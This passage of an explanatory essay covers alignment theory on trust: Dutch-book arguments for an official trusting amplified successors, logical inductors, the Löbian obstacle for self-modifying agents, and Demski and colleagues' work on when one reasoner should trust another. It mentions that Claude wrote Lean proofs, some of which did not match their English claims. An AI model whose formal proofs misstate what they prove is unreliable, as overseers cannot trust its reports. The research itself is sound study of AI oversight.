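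Such a theorem would show that an amplified official trusts later amplified officials, but the original official, who has not yet consulted anyone, would also need a reason to trust the first of them. The same argument might work for each step from H₀ to H₁, H₁ to H₂ and so on, if the official would also repair Dutch books between those levels.

A more serious limitation is that the official can remove the Dutch book, and with it the 40-cent loss, either by fixing the deliberation so that it stops favouring the wrong design or by just starting to trust it. A logical inductor has some protection against misplaced trust because its criterion excludes more than guaranteed losses. Suppose someone always assigns a 5% probability to a distant digit of pi being 7 and spreads the other 95% over the other nine digits. If nobody can calculate the digits in time, no bettor has a guaranteed win, but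 one who keeps buying bets on 7 at 5 cents will make a steady profit as the results arrive. Demski's assumption would have to cover steady losses like these as well as guaranteed ones.

Moral questions get even less protection. The bookmaker above has no stake in which design is cheaper, because the official buys back the only ticket that depends on it. The same scheme therefore works for μ, the claim that saving every passenger ten minutes a day is better than preventing one death a year, even if nothing ever settles μ. A logical inductor must come to trust its later opinion of μ, even though that opinion may depend on the order in which the traders are numbered. Trust alone is weak evidence that an amplified person's moral conclusions are right.

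### Trusting a successor

Demski has since studied trust more generally, starting from the question of when an agent would leave its successor alone. His project description *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) treats self-trust as the main obstacle to preventing harmful self-modification. Earlier researchers imagined agents that accept a successor only after proving that its conclusions will be true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove, for every statement, that if the system proves the statement, then the statement is true. An agent therefore can't fully certify a successor that reasons from the same axioms, a difficulty that the wiki entry *tiling agents* calls the Löbian obstacle.

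The obstacle does not apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. They also want this trust to hold when the first agent can't predict what the second will do. By their definition, the official trusts the amplified version if the official would not want to change how that version makes decisions. The official also can't be expected to predict those decisions, since nobody would need an amplified human whose answers they could already predict.

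Demski and colleagues' best theorem concerns an agent that knows only that its later decisions will follow the same rule as its present ones. Under several assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the agent expects "the best option, whatever it is" to turn out at least as well as it would expect if it already knew which option that was. Demski and colleagues consider this too strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it.

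Another assumption is that each modification changes only one decision. They expect that it can be relaxed, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn, because no agent can learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good. Handing all future decisions to an amplified official would be such a change.

Demski now concentrates on a setting with two different reasoners, which is closer to the one Christiano had in mind. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents the progress of AI. He wants to find out when the first inductor should trust the second.

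In *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), Demski describes work with Anson Berns that extends the results of Dorst and colleagues to logical inductors. This gives a criterion for when one inductor should trust another. They have used it to test specific proposals, with Berns looking mainly for negative results and Demski for positive ones. Anthropic's model Claude did most of the mathematics and wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Demski is rewriting the results by hand, partly because he has several times found a Lean theorem that did not match the English claim it was supposed to express.

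The model leaves out self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of low ridership that leads the city to cut services. It also covers only which goal to give an AI, not whether training would produce an AI with that goal. To apply the results to a particular official, someone would still have to represent that official as a logical inductor.
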